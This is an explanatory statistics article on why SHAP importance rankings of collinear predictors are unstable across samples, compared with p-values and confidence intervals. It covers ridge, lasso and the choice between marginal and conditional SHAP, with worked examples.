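# SHAP values from one fitted model when predictors are collinear and p-values do not help

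## What do SHAP values and p-values say about a fitted model?

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) splits a single prediction of a statistical or machine-learning model among the input variables. Lundberg and Lee introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), and analysts in medicine, finance and many other fields now use it routinely. Many of them also average the size of each variable's share over many cases and treat the averages as a ranking of the variables by importance.

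P-values, the older way of judging variables in a regression, rank them poorly in two common situations. When predictors are strongly correlated, p-values can be large for variables that matter, and when the sample is very large, nearly every p-value is tiny. A SHAP ranking seems to avoid both problems because it is computed directly from the fitted model and gives every variable a number, but how much to trust it depends on what SHAP values and p-values measure.

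SHAP values and p-values both start from a fitted model, which is the output of one run of a training procedure on one sample of data. For example, an analyst collects 200 rows and picks a class of models, such as linear regressions or ensembles of decision trees. An algorithm then searches that class for a model with a small prediction error on those rows. Another 200 rows from the same population would give a somewhat different model. Many algorithms also use random numbers, so the same rows can yield a different model on a second run. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, write the fitted model as f = train(s), where s is the random seed. The fitted model is an estimate of the process that generates the outcome, which nobody observes directly.

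### The Shapley formula

The formula at the core of SHAP is older than machine learning. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 for cooperative games, in which players form coalitions and each coalition earns some sum. Write v(S) for what coalition S earns. If all d players cooperate, Shapley's share for player j is

φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves j out, and |S| is the number of players in S. The difference v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) is what j adds by joining S. The fraction in front of it is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the members of S are already present when j arrives, if the players arrive in random order. A player's Shapley value is therefore the average amount the player adds on arrival.

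Shapley proved that his division is the only one with all four properties that Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, call efficiency, symmetry, the null player property and linearity. Efficiency means that the shares add up to what the full group earns minus what the empty group earns. Symmetry means that two players who add the same amount to every coalition receive the same share. The null player property means that a player who never adds anything receives zero. Linearity means that when two games are added together, each player's share in the combined game is the sum of that player's shares in the separate games.

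To apply the formula to a model, SHAP treats the input variables as players and the prediction for one case as the sum they earn together. Most models need a value for every input, so a variable can't simply be left out, as Herren and Hahn (2022) explain in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*. SHAP software instead keeps the case's own values for the variables in the coalition, fills in the rest from background data, and averages the resulting predictions.

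Invented numbers show the arithmetic. Suppose a model predicts how many days a patient will stay in hospital from age and blood lactate, and its average prediction is 4 days. With this patient's age fixed and lactate filled in from other patients, the prediction averages 6 days. With lactate fixed and age filled in, it averages 5. With both of the patient's own values, it is 10. There are two variables, so each weight in the formula is 1/2:

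- age: ½ × (6 − 4) + ½ × (10 − 5) = 3.5 days
- lactate: ½ × (5 − 4) + ½ × (10 − 6) = 2.5 days

The shares add up to 6 days, the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction. Age adds 2 days if it comes first and 5 if it comes after lactate, because the two variables reinforce each other in this model. The formula averages the two amounts. The computation grows quickly with the number of variables. With 21 variables, the formula uses 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, coalitions for each variable in each case, so practical software relies on approximations and on shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

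### From SHAP values to a ranking

A SHAP value is the part of the difference between one prediction and the average prediction that the Shapley formula assigns to one variable. This definition leaves open whether the fill-in values for the absent variables should reflect their correlation with the variables present. The original paper defines SHAP values with that correlation but often drops it as an approximation. According to Whitehouse and colleagues, the most widely used software now ignores it by design. The calculations here do the same.

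For a linear model the convention makes the formula collapse into something simple. Lundberg and Lee show that the SHAP value of variable j is its coefficient times the distance of the case from the variable's mean. Take a two-predictor example in which x1 and x2 are standard normal variables (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with correlation 0.95, and the outcome is

y = 0.5·x1 + 0.3·x2 + noise,

where the noise has standard deviation 1. Suppose for a moment that a fitted regression recovers the coefficients exactly. A case with x1 = 1.2 and x2 = 0.9 then has SHAP values of 0.60 for x1 and 0.27 for x2. Its prediction is 0.87, against an average prediction of zero.

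The usual ranking score is the mean absolute SHAP, which is the average size of a variable's SHAP values over many cases, ignoring their signs. If the signs were kept, positive and negative values would cancel. A standard normal variable lies on average √(2/π), or about 0.80, away from its mean, so the mean absolute SHAP in the example is 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.40 for x1 and 0.80 × 0.3 = 0.24 for x2. Ning, Ong and colleagues (2022), in *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning*, call this score a heuristic measure of importance. The description fits because the score measures only how far a variable moves the predictions. The calculation does not use the outcome y, so a variable that moves the predictions a long way in the wrong direction also gets a high score.

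Lundberg and Lee prove that SHAP is the only method of its kind with three properties. Local accuracy is the adding-up property from the hospital example. Missingness means that an absent input gets no credit. Consistency means that if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its credit does not fall. The first two properties concern a single given function f, and consistency compares two functions. None of the three involves a sample or a population.

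If training on an unlucky sample gives x2 a coefficient of 0.05 when the true one is 0.3, the SHAP values for x2 will be small, and they will describe the model correctly. If the training procedure drops x2, its SHAP value is zero for every case. Caraker and colleagues, who study the instability of SHAP rankings, say they are not criticising SHAP, which correctly computes Shapley values for each model. Whitehouse and colleagues similarly distinguish the SHAP values of a fitted model from those of the true regression function, which is the average outcome at each combination of inputs. A doctor deciding which patient attributes should guide the use of a risky drug wants the SHAP values of the true function, but ordinary software computes those of the fitted model.

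Shapley regression values, an older method that statisticians developed for linear models with correlated predictors, reflect the data a little more directly than SHAP values do. They require a separate fit for every subset of the variables, so the difference v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) compares a model trained with j to one trained without it. SHAP instead averages predictions from a single fixed model. This takes far less computation, but SHAP values don't show what the training procedure would have produced without a variable.

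### Standard errors and collinearity

A p-value depends on the sample as well as the model. A coefficient is estimated from one sample, and its standard error is the standard deviation that the estimate would have over many samples of the same size. The t-statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, and the p-value converts it into a probability. In the American Statistical Association's definition, which *Meaningful Associations Redux* quotes, the p-value is the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a data summary at least as extreme as the one observed. For a regression coefficient, the specified model normally sets that coefficient to zero and keeps all the other predictors, so the p-value for x2 concerns what x2 adds to a model that already contains x1. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

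Collinearity is strong correlation among the predictors, so that one is largely predictable from the others. The usual gauge is the variance inflation factor, or VIF, the factor by which collinearity multiplies the variance of an estimated coefficient:

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

Here R² is the share of the predictor's variance that a regression on the other predictors explains. Penn State's *Detecting Multicollinearity Using Variance Inflation Factors* uses blood pressure data from 20 patients as an example. The other five predictors, including body surface area, explain 88.12 per cent of the variance of weight, so the VIF of weight is 1/(1 − 0.8812) = 8.42. The page's rule of thumb is that a VIF above 4 warrants a closer look and one above 10 is serious. Checking only pairwise correlations can miss collinearity, because a predictor can be nearly a linear combination of several others without correlating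 strongly with any one of them.

In the two-predictor example R² is 0.95², or 0.9025, and the VIF is 10.3. The variance is inflated because a regression can estimate the separate effect of x1 only from variation in x1 at a given x2, which is 9.75 per cent of the variance of x1. Two hundred rows therefore give about as much information on that coefficient as 20 rows would with uncorrelated predictors. The standard error is √(10.3/200), or 0.23, compared with 0.07 without the correlation.

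The typical t-statistics are then 0.5/0.23, about 2.2, for x1 and 0.3/0.23, about 1.3, for x2. The corresponding p-values are roughly 0.03 and 0.19, so x1 narrowly passes the conventional 5 per cent threshold and x2 does not. Actual t-statistics vary around these typical values with a standard deviation of about 1. Across samples, x1 would pass that threshold about six times out of ten and x2 about one time in four. In about 15 per cent of samples, neither would pass.

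Yet the two predictors are jointly significant. The F-test, which tests whether all the coefficients could be zero at once, gives an F-statistic of about 62, with a p-value near 10⁻²¹. Regressing y on x1 alone or x2 alone gives a t-statistic of about 11 either way. The sample therefore provides strong evidence that at least one of the two predicts y, but it lacks evidence on how to divide the effect between them, and the separate p-values depend on that evidence.

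The same pattern appears in real data. Lecture slides from the University of Chicago show a regression of student achievement on measures of family background, peer group and school resources, with 70 observations. The correlations among the three predictors lie between 0.96 and 0.99. None of the predictors is individually significant, although the overall F-statistic is 5.72 with a p-value of 0.0015, and the coefficient for school resources is negative. An analyst who relied on the individual p-values might drop all three predictors and lose all of the model's explanatory power, about a fifth of the variance in achievement.

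### Very large samples

More data solves this problem, but p-values can then become too small to tell the predictors apart, because t-statistics grow with the square root of the sample size. With 20,000 rows, the standard error in the two-predictor example falls to 0.023 and the t-statistics rise to about 22 and 13. Statistical software prints both p-values as below 0.001. A third predictor, uncorrelated with the others and with a coefficient of only 0.05, would have a t-statistic of about 7 and the same printed p-value.

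| Two-predictor example | 200 rows, if uncorrelated | 200 rows, correlation 0.95 | 20,000 rows, correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.023 |
| t-statistic, x1 | 7.1 | 2.2 | 22 |
| t-statistic, x2 | 4.2 | 1.3 | 13 |
| p-value, x1 | < 0.001 | 0.03 | < 0.001 |
| p-value, x2 | < 0.001 | 0.19 | < 0.001 |
| 95% interval, x1 | 0.36 to 0.64 | 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.46 to 0.54 |
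| 95% interval, x2 | 0.16 to 0.44 | −0.15 to 0.75 | 0.26 to 0.34 |

The coefficients are 0.5 and 0.3 in every column. A p-value measures the evidence against a zero effect, and that evidence depends on the amount of data and the correlation among the predictors as well as the size of the effect. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* shows the effect of sample size with two groups whose means are 10 and 12, each with a standard deviation of 5. The p-value is 0.65 with 3 observations per group and 0.000001 with 300 per group, although the means and standard deviations are the same.

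In *Addressing threats to validity in large dataset research*, Yoo and Ioannidis (2026) simulated a regression on ten predictors. Two had meaningful effects on the outcome, two had trivial effects, and four had no connection with it. The other two had no effect and were associated with the outcome only through an unmeasured confounder, a hidden variable that influences both. With 1,000 rows, only the strongest real effects were consistently highly significant. With a million rows, the trivial effects and the confounded associations looked nearly as significant as the meaningful effects, so p-values could barely separate them. The confounded predictors are also a problem for SHAP, because a regression gives them non-zero coefficients and therefore non-zero SHAP values.

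### What t-statistics and intervals still show

Much of the large-sample problem with p-values comes from how they are reported. A table prints "< 0.001" for a t-statistic of 22 and for one of 13, but the full regression output shows both statistics. *A Statistical Note on Analyzing and Interpreting Individual-Level Epidemiological Data* suggests dropping the tests in such cases and publishing estimates with 95 per cent confidence intervals. In the example, the intervals for x1 and x2 do not overlap at 20,000 rows, so the order of the two coefficients is clear. At 200 rows they overlap almost completely, so the order is uncertain. For a plain regression with comparable units, an analyst who reports the intervals may not need another ranking.

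A t-statistic is not an importance score either, because it depends on both the size of an effect and the precision of its estimate. Ning, Ong and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley variable importance clouds for interpretable machine learning*, fitted a logistic regression (a regression for yes-or-no outcomes) to predict whether people reoffend within two years. The model has six binary predictors with hardly any collinearity (all VIFs are below 1.1), and every p-value is reported as below 0.001.

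The table below shows the published coefficients and standard errors. It omits the coefficients' signs, which depend on how each variable is coded. Each t-statistic is the coefficient divided by its standard error. The last column gives the mean absolute SHAP value on the model's log-odds scale, calculated with the linear SHAP formula. For a two-valued predictor with coefficient b and a share q of people in one group, this is 2q(1 − q) × |b|. The group shares come from the 2022 journal version of the study.

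| Predictor | Coefficient | Standard error | t-statistic | Mean absolute SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior criminal history | 0.854 | 0.061 | 14.0 | 0.36 |
| Juvenile criminal history | 0.865 | 0.084 | 10.3 | 0.20 |
| Age (20 or under) | 1.500 | 0.187 | 8.0 | 0.09 |
| Race | 0.416 | 0.053 | 7.8 | 0.21 |
| Gender | 0.384 | 0.068 | 5.6 | 0.12 |
| Current charge | 0.254 | 0.056 | 4.5 | 0.12 |

Youth has by far the largest coefficient, the third-largest t-statistic and the lowest mean absolute SHAP. These results are consistent because being 20 or younger shifts the predicted risk a great deal, but only 3 per cent of the people in the data are that young, so the variable hardly changes the prediction for most of them. Race has a modest coefficient but ranks second by SHAP because it splits the data almost in half. The SHAP ranking that Ning and colleagues publish for this model has the same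 top three and also puts age last. Which column to use as the measure of importance depends on the question. It would be the coefficient for advising one 19-year-old, and the mean absolute SHAP for describing what drives the model's predictions across the whole population.

### Why analysts turn to the SHAP ranking

SHAP puts variables with different units and spreads on the common scale of the prediction, which is one good reason to use it. Another is that it applies to any model. Random forests and neural networks have no table of coefficients and standard errors, so an analyst needs another way to judge which inputs matter.

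With correlated predictors, the reason for using SHAP is more practical. SHAP always produces a ranking, because each variable gets a single number, its mean absolute SHAP value, and exact ties almost never occur. No variable comes back as "not significant". Ning and colleagues turned to SHAP in a study of deaths in intensive care, where tiny p-values and collinearity together had made the 21 predictors hard to rank. Other clinical researchers go directly to the ranking. In *Construction and validation of a 28-day mortality prediction model for refeeding syndrome*, the researchers computed SHAP values for one logistic regression and ranked partial pressure of oxygen, mean blood glucose and age highest. *Shapley variable importance cloud for machine learning models* (2022) describes the dominant practice as explaining a model after the fact with importance scores, such as aggregated SHAP values,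 without uncertainty intervals.

In the two-predictor example with 200 rows, the regression output shows how uncertain the coefficient of x2 is, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.75. The standard SHAP bar chart for the same model leaves this uncertainty out, and its longer bar belongs to whichever predictor happened to get the larger coefficient in that sample. Multiplying the ends of the coefficient intervals by the same factor of 0.80 gives plausible bar lengths of 0.04 to 0.76 for x1 and 0 to 0.60 for x2. All of this uncertainty comes from the coefficients, because the SHAP calculation is exact for a linear model.

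## Why does the SHAP ranking of two correlated predictors change from sample to sample?

In a linear model, a variable's mean absolute SHAP value is the size of its estimated coefficient multiplied by a measure of the variable's spread. The ranking is therefore subject to the full sampling error of the coefficients, which is large when two predictors are strongly correlated. In the two-predictor example with 200 rows, x2 ranks above x1 in about a third of samples, even though x2 has the smaller true coefficient.

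### The SHAP score of a linear model

The derivation follows the usual software convention of ignoring the correlation between absent and present variables. Researchers call this version marginal or interventional SHAP. Take a fitted linear model

f(x) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b_d·x_d

and write μ(j) for the mean of variable j. The average of a linear function over many background rows equals the function's value at the average row. With the variables in coalition S fixed at the case's own values, the average prediction is therefore

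v(S) = b₀ + Σ b(i)·x(i) over the variables in S + Σ b(i)·μ(i) over the others.

When variable j joins S, one term changes, from b(j)·μ(j) to b(j)·x(j). So j adds b(j)·(x(j) − μ(j)), whichever variables arrived earlier. The Shapley formula averages these identical amounts with weights that sum to 1, which leaves

φ(j) = b(j)·(x(j) − μ(j)).

This is the linear formula used above, which contains no correlation term and which Lundberg and Lee state for independent inputs. The proof in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) also needs independence, because it fills in absent variables from their distribution given the variables present. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) point out in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that marginal SHAP gives the same formula even when the inputs are correlated.

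*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that filling in with the mean makes the credit for a two-valued variable such as gender independent of its coding. Swapping 0 and 1 reverses the sign of both the coefficient and the distance from the mean, so their product stays the same. Herren and Hahn show that in any model without interactions, a variable's SHAP value similarly simplifies to its own main effect. In one of their examples, the function −2x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.5x₃ has SHAP values of −2, 1.5 and 0.5 when every input is 1 and every mean is 0.

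Averaging the absolute SHAP values over many cases gives

mean absolute SHAP of j = |b(j)| × average of |x(j) − μ(j)|.

The second factor, the variable's mean absolute deviation, is 0.80 for both x1 and x2, which gives true scores of 0.40 and 0.24. Because this factor is the same for both variables, ranking them by SHAP is the same as ranking them by the size of their coefficients.

Logistic regression works the same way on the log-odds scale, where the model is linear. The formula fails on the probability scale because the effect of one variable on a probability depends on the values of the others.

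### A stable sum and an unstable split

Least squares estimates both coefficients from one sample. With standardised predictors, correlation ρ, noise variance σ² and n rows, the standard regression formulas are approximately

- variance of each estimate: σ² / (n(1 − ρ²))
- covariance of the two estimates: −ρσ² / (n(1 − ρ²))

The covariance is negative, and the correlation between the two estimates is −ρ, here −0.95. A sample that overstates the effect of x1 nearly always understates the effect of x2 by a similar amount. Combining the two formulas gives the variances of the difference and the sum:

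- variance of b₁ − b₂: 2σ² / (n(1 − ρ))
- variance of b₁ + b₂: 2σ² / (n(1 + ρ))

Collinearity makes the sum of the two coefficients easier to estimate and their difference much harder. With 200 rows and ρ = 0.95, the standard error is 0.07 for the sum and 0.45 for the difference. Without correlation, both would be 0.10.

The ranking changes because x1 and x2 rarely differ by much. The variance of x1 − x2 is 0.1, while the variance of x1 + x2 is 3.9. As a result, 200 rows give only as precise a comparison of the two coefficients as 10 rows would if the predictors were uncorrelated.

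The table shows how ordinary sampling error changes the SHAP scores. The sum of the coefficients stays at its true value of 0.8, while their difference is one standard error above or below its true value of 0.2. In about a third of samples, the difference falls outside this range.

| | Difference one standard error too high | True coefficients | Difference one standard error too low |
|---|---|---|---|
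| Coefficient of x1 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Coefficient of x2 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, x1 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, x2 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Mean absolute SHAP of the pair | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

x1 looks about nine times as important as x2 in the first column, but x2 looks almost twice as important as x1 in the last. Yet the two models' predictions have a correlation of 0.98, so an analyst who checked only their accuracy would see little difference between them.

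The last row adds the two SHAP values within each case before taking the absolute value and averaging. This summarizes the pair better than adding the two bars. In about one sample in ten, one of the coefficients comes out negative, and the sum of the bars is then too large because each bar averages absolute values, so opposite signs don't cancel.

A small real dataset shows the same pattern. *Average group effect of strongly correlated predictor variables is estimable* (Tsao, 2018) uses 13 measurements of the heat that cement gives off as it hardens, with four ingredients as predictors. Two of them, tricalcium silicate and dicalcium silicate, have a correlation of −0.97. Tsao reverses the sign of one so that the correlation is positive, and standardises both. Their coefficients are then 27.5 and 8.4, with standard errors of 36.8 and 38.8. Their average is 17.9, with a standard error of only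 1.6. These figures imply a standard error of about 76 for the gap of 19 between the coefficients. A SHAP chart of this regression would probably show a much longer bar for one silicate than for the other, although the data provide almost no evidence for that order.

Tsao also proves that the effect is general. As the correlations within a group of q standardised predictors approach 1, the variance of their average coefficient falls towards a lower bound, 1/q of its value when the predictors are uncorrelated.

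### How often the order reverses

The SHAP ranking puts x2 first when |b₂| is larger than |b₁|. The sum of the estimated coefficients is about 0.8 with a standard error of 0.07, so it is practically never negative, and the order therefore reverses when the estimated difference b₁ − b₂ is below zero. The true difference is 0.2 and its estimate has a standard error of 0.447, so under a normal distribution the estimate falls below zero in 33 per cent of samples. If the predictors were uncorrelated, the standard error would be 0.1 and the order would reverse in 2 per cent of samples.

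Two research groups with separate samples of 200 rows would get opposite orders for x1 and x2 about 44 per cent of the time. For a yes-or-no outcome with the same coefficients on the log-odds scale, the chance that a single sample reverses the true order would rise to roughly 40 per cent, because each row carries less information.

In general, the reversal rate is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −Δ√(n(1 − ρ)/2)/σ, where Δ is the true gap between the coefficients. The table gives the rate for the example, where Δ = 0.2.

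| Correlation | 200 rows | 2,000 rows | 20,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | < 0.01% | < 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 8% | < 0.01% | < 0.01% |
| 0.8 | 19% | 0.2% | < 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 26% | 2% | < 0.01% |
| 0.95 | 33% | 8% | < 0.01% |
| 0.99 | 42% | 26% | 2% |

Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, derive a formula like the SHAP one for permutation importance, which is the rise in a model's error after shuffling one variable's values. In a linear model, the square root of that rise is the coefficient times the variable's standard deviation times √2. They conclude that collinearity has little effect on permutation importance, although it shrinks t-statistics. Their derivation assumes that the estimated coefficients equal the true ones, and they expect this assumption to matter little. It matters a great deal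 for a ranking from a single sample, because collinearity affects both permutation importance and mean absolute SHAP entirely through the estimation error that the assumption removes.

Ignoring signs also gives useless variables a positive score. If x2 had no effect but still had a correlation of 0.95 with x1, its estimated coefficient would scatter around zero with a standard error of 0.23, and its average score over many samples would be 0.14. That is more than half of x2's score in the example where its real effect is 0.3. Without the correlation, its average score would be about 0.05.

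The ranking changes only when the analyst fits the regression to new rows, or to resamples that imitate them. Least squares is deterministic, so the same 200 rows give the same coefficients and the same SHAP ranking every time. An analyst who changes only the random seed will see an identical chart and may take the ranking for stable. Caraker and colleagues prove that, under collinearity, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete. One of the ways out they list is to use a deterministic model class that produces a single model, but least squares fits that description only as long as the data stay fixed.

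### What a larger sample does and does not fix

With 20,000 rows, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.045. The true difference is then about 4.5 standard errors from zero, and the order reverses in about 4 samples in a million. More data removes this source of instability when the linear model is correctly specified and the coefficients really differ. In this example, the reversal rate falls to 5 per cent at about 2,700 rows and to 1 per cent at about 5,400.

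If the gap between the two coefficients is ten times smaller, the ranking needs a hundred times as many rows to be equally stable. With a true difference of 0.02, the order would reverse in 33 per cent of samples even with 20,000 rows. If the coefficients are exactly equal, either order is equally likely at any sample size.

Correct specification matters just as much, and collinear predictors are unusually sensitive to small departures from it. Suppose the analyst measures x1 with random error whose variance is 5 per cent of the variance of x1. In an unlimited sample, least squares would then give x1 a coefficient of 0.33 and x2 a coefficient of 0.46, because x2 is so close to the true x1 that it picks up much of the effect the noisy measurement misses. The SHAP scores would be 0.27 for x1 and 0.37 for x2, which is the wrong order. This error would be hard to distinguish from sampling noise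 with 200 rows, but with 20,000 rows nearly every sample would put x2 first and the confidence intervals would support the wrong ranking.

### Ridge and lasso penalties

Analysts often add a penalty for large coefficients to the least-squares criterion when predictors are collinear. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared coefficients. *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) introduced the lasso, which penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and can set some coefficients to exactly zero. Both methods can improve predictions, but neither changes which of the two predictors in the example ranks first.

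A short argument shows why. Suppose that x1 has the larger covariance with y in a particular sample, and that the analyst has standardised both predictors, as is usual with penalties. For two coefficients b₁ and b₂, the squared error per row equals a constant plus

b₁² + b₂² + 2ρb₁b₂ − 2(c₁b₁ + c₂b₂)

where c₁ and c₂ are the covariances of x1 and x2 with y. Exchanging the values of b₁ and b₂ leaves the first three terms unchanged, and it leaves the ridge and lasso penalties unchanged too. Only the last term responds, and the error is smaller when the larger coefficient belongs to the predictor with the larger covariance. Least squares, ridge and lasso all follow this rule, so they all agree on the order in every sample, apart from ties when the lasso removes both predictors. All of them get it wrong in the same 33 per cent of samples.

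Ridge shrinks the gap between the two predictors. For this pair it multiplies the sum of the least-squares coefficients by n(1 + ρ)/(n(1 + ρ) + λ) and their difference by n(1 − ρ)/(n(1 − ρ) + λ), where λ is the weight of the penalty. With 200 rows and λ = 10, the sum keeps 97.5 per cent of its value and the difference keeps half. The true coefficients of 0.50 and 0.30 become 0.44 and 0.34, and the SHAP scores become 0.35 and 0.27. The standard error of the difference also halves, so the reversal rate stays the same. The bars vary about half as much from sample to sample, which makes the chart look steadier, but their order is just as unreliable.

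Zou and Hastie (2005) prove in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* that, under a ridge-type penalty, the difference between two coefficients of the same sign cannot exceed an amount proportional to √(2(1 − ρ))/λ. As the correlation ρ approaches 1, the two coefficients must therefore become equal.

When two predictors both have positive least-squares coefficients, Tibshirani shows that the lasso subtracts the same amount from each and stops at zero, whatever the correlation between the predictors. The gap between the coefficients stays the same until the smaller one reaches zero, but their ratio grows. For example, subtracting 0.1 turns 0.50 and 0.30 into 0.40 and 0.20, so x1 looks twice as important as x2 instead of 1.7 times.

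The penalty's strength affects how often the lasso drops a predictor. The table gives these rates for the two-predictor example with 200 rows, calculated from the sampling distribution of the least-squares coefficients.

| Amount subtracted from each coefficient | Lasso drops x2 | Lasso drops x1 | Lasso drops either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13% | 2% | 16% |
| 0.10 | 19% | 4% | 23% |
| 0.20 | 33% | 9% | 42% |
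| 0.30 | 50% | 19% | 69% |

Under light penalties, the lasso keeps both predictors in most samples, so Caraker and colleagues overstate when they write that it selects exactly one predictor from each correlated group, making the ratio between the scores infinite at any correlation above zero. Zou and Hastie more carefully write that it tends to select one variable from a highly correlated group. They add that the choice is arbitrary, but for this pair it follows the sample covariances with y. Their description fits best when two predictors are identical. The lasso then has no unique solution, since any division of the total between the two copies fits equally well, whereas ridge gives both the same coefficient.

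When the lasso drops x1, the SHAP chart shows a substantial bar for x2 and none for x1, even though x1 has the larger true effect. This loss is more serious when there are many predictors. Chen and colleagues tested it on gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random as causes, simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes plus noise, and ranked all the genes by mean absolute SHAP. An elastic net, which combines the ridge and lasso penalties, recovered more of the 40 true genes than a lasso did, probably because a causal gene no longer scores zero when the model gives more weight to one of its close correlates. The elastic net helps such genes stand out from the hundreds of irrelevant ones, but the two-predictor algebra gives no reason to expect it to rank two close correlates more reliably.

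## Does the ranking depend on how SHAP treats missing predictors?

The SHAP scores so far come from marginal SHAP, which fills in absent variables without regard to those present. Conditional SHAP accounts for the correlation between absent and present variables, and gives correlated predictors more similar scores. In the two-predictor example, it shrinks the gap between x1 and x2 but never changes their order. With a third predictor or a non-linear model, the two versions can rank the same variables differently.

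### Two ways to fill in an absent variable

Both versions apply the Shapley formula to the same fitted model f. They differ in v(S), the average prediction when only the variables in S keep the case's own values:

- marginal SHAP: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]
- conditional SHAP: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

SHAP evaluates the model with only some of a case's predictors known and fills in the rest from the data. Marginal SHAP draws the missing values from all rows, while conditional SHAP draws them only from rows that match the case on the known predictors. For example, if a model predicts hospital days from age and lactate and only the patient's age of 80 is known, marginal SHAP fills in the lactate values of patients of every age, while conditional SHAP uses those of other 80-year-olds. The two methods give the same results when the predictors are independent.

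With the fitted coefficients at their true values of 0.5 and 0.3, conditional and marginal SHAP make different predictions from x1 alone for the case with x1 = 1.2 and x2 = 0.9. Conditional SHAP fills in the average x2 among rows with x1 = 1.2, which is 0.95 × 1.2 = 1.14, and predicts 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 1.14 = 0.94. Marginal SHAP fills in the overall mean of x2, which is zero, and predicts 0.60.

| Variables present | v(S), marginal | v(S), conditional |
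|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| x2 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| x1 and x2 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Under conditional SHAP, x1 adds 0.94 if it comes first and only 0.17 if it comes after x2, because x2 has already revealed most of what x1 would. The average is 0.56, compared with 0.60 under marginal SHAP. The value for x2 rises from 0.27 to 0.31. In general, for two standardised predictors whose conditional means are linear, as they are for normal variables,

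φ(1) = b₁x₁ + ½ρ(b₂x₁ − b₁x₂)

and φ(2) is the same with the subscripts exchanged. The term with ρ moves credit from one predictor to the other without changing the total.

### Why researchers disagree

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend marginal SHAP with a causal argument. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output, so an analyst finds out what one input does by setting its value and leaving the others alone. Setting x1 does not change x2, so x2 should keep its overall distribution, which gives the marginal formula. The argument concerns only the numbers that go into the model, so it needs no assumption about causes in the outside world, such as whether age affects lactate.

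Janzing and colleagues give the example of a model f(x1, x2) = x1, where both inputs are 0 or 1 and are always equal. The average prediction is ½. For a case with both inputs at 1, marginal SHAP gives ½ to x1 and nothing to x2. Conditional SHAP gives ¼ to each, because x1 can be inferred from x2 even though the function never uses x2. They conclude that trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional formula better makes it worse.

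In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland argue that v(S) should be the best guess of the model's prediction given only the values of the predictors in S. Under squared error, that is the conditional average. They also object to marginal SHAP because real predictors are very rarely independent. When predictors are dependent, marginal SHAP evaluates the model at combinations of values that do not occur, where the output "holds little practical relevance" (*shapr*, 2025).

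Such combinations are common in the two-predictor example. In the data, x1 and x2 differ by more than 0.95 in about 0.3 per cent of rows, but if x2 comes from a random other row, they differ by that much about half the time. A linear model extends its line to these points and gives unsurprising predictions. A tree ensemble or neural network may predict anything there, since no training row constrains it.

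Aas and colleagues tested their estimators on simulated data with three predictors, refitting the model on 2,000 new rows in each of ten batches and explaining 100 test cases each time. With a linear model and normal predictors, all their estimators beat the standard marginal method when the correlation exceeded 0.05. But they measured error as the distance from the exact conditional SHAP values, so the experiment shows that their estimators approximate conditional SHAP well and can't show that conditional SHAP is the right target.

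Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP a catch-22. They object that marginal SHAP depends on how the model behaves away from the data. They cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on a protected attribute for realistic cases but behave differently on the artificial combinations that SHAP software generates, so the explanations look fair. They object that conditional SHAP needs a model of how the predictors relate to each other, and that its values depend on which variables the analyst lists.

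The two-predictor example shows how conditional SHAP values depend on the list of predictors. Suppose the analyst adds an exact copy of x2 as a third column, which the model ignores, so every prediction stays the same. For the case above, the conditional SHAP value of x1 falls from 0.56 to 0.43, and x2 and its copy get 0.22 each. The marginal values of x1 and x2 stay at 0.60 and 0.27, and the copy gets zero.

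Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP should depend on the purpose, because marginal SHAP is "true to the model" and conditional SHAP is "true to the data". They trained a linear model to predict death within five years for 25,535 people from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Marginal SHAP gives body mass index no credit. Conditional SHAP gives it some, mostly at the expense of the other variables, because it correlates with them. This would mislead someone who wants to know which variables the formula contains. It can help an auditor who suspects that a model reconstructs a sensitive attribute from its correlates, though Chen and colleagues note that a plain correlation analysis can detect this too.

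One test of marginal SHAP uses a logistic regression for loan defaults. It ranks each applicant's variables by SHAP value, sets them to their means one after another, and records how fast the predicted log-odds of default fall. They fall much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This result is almost guaranteed, because in a model that is linear in the log-odds, setting a variable to its mean removes exactly its marginal SHAP value. The test also changes each variable without changing the variables correlated with it, which a real applicant often can't do.

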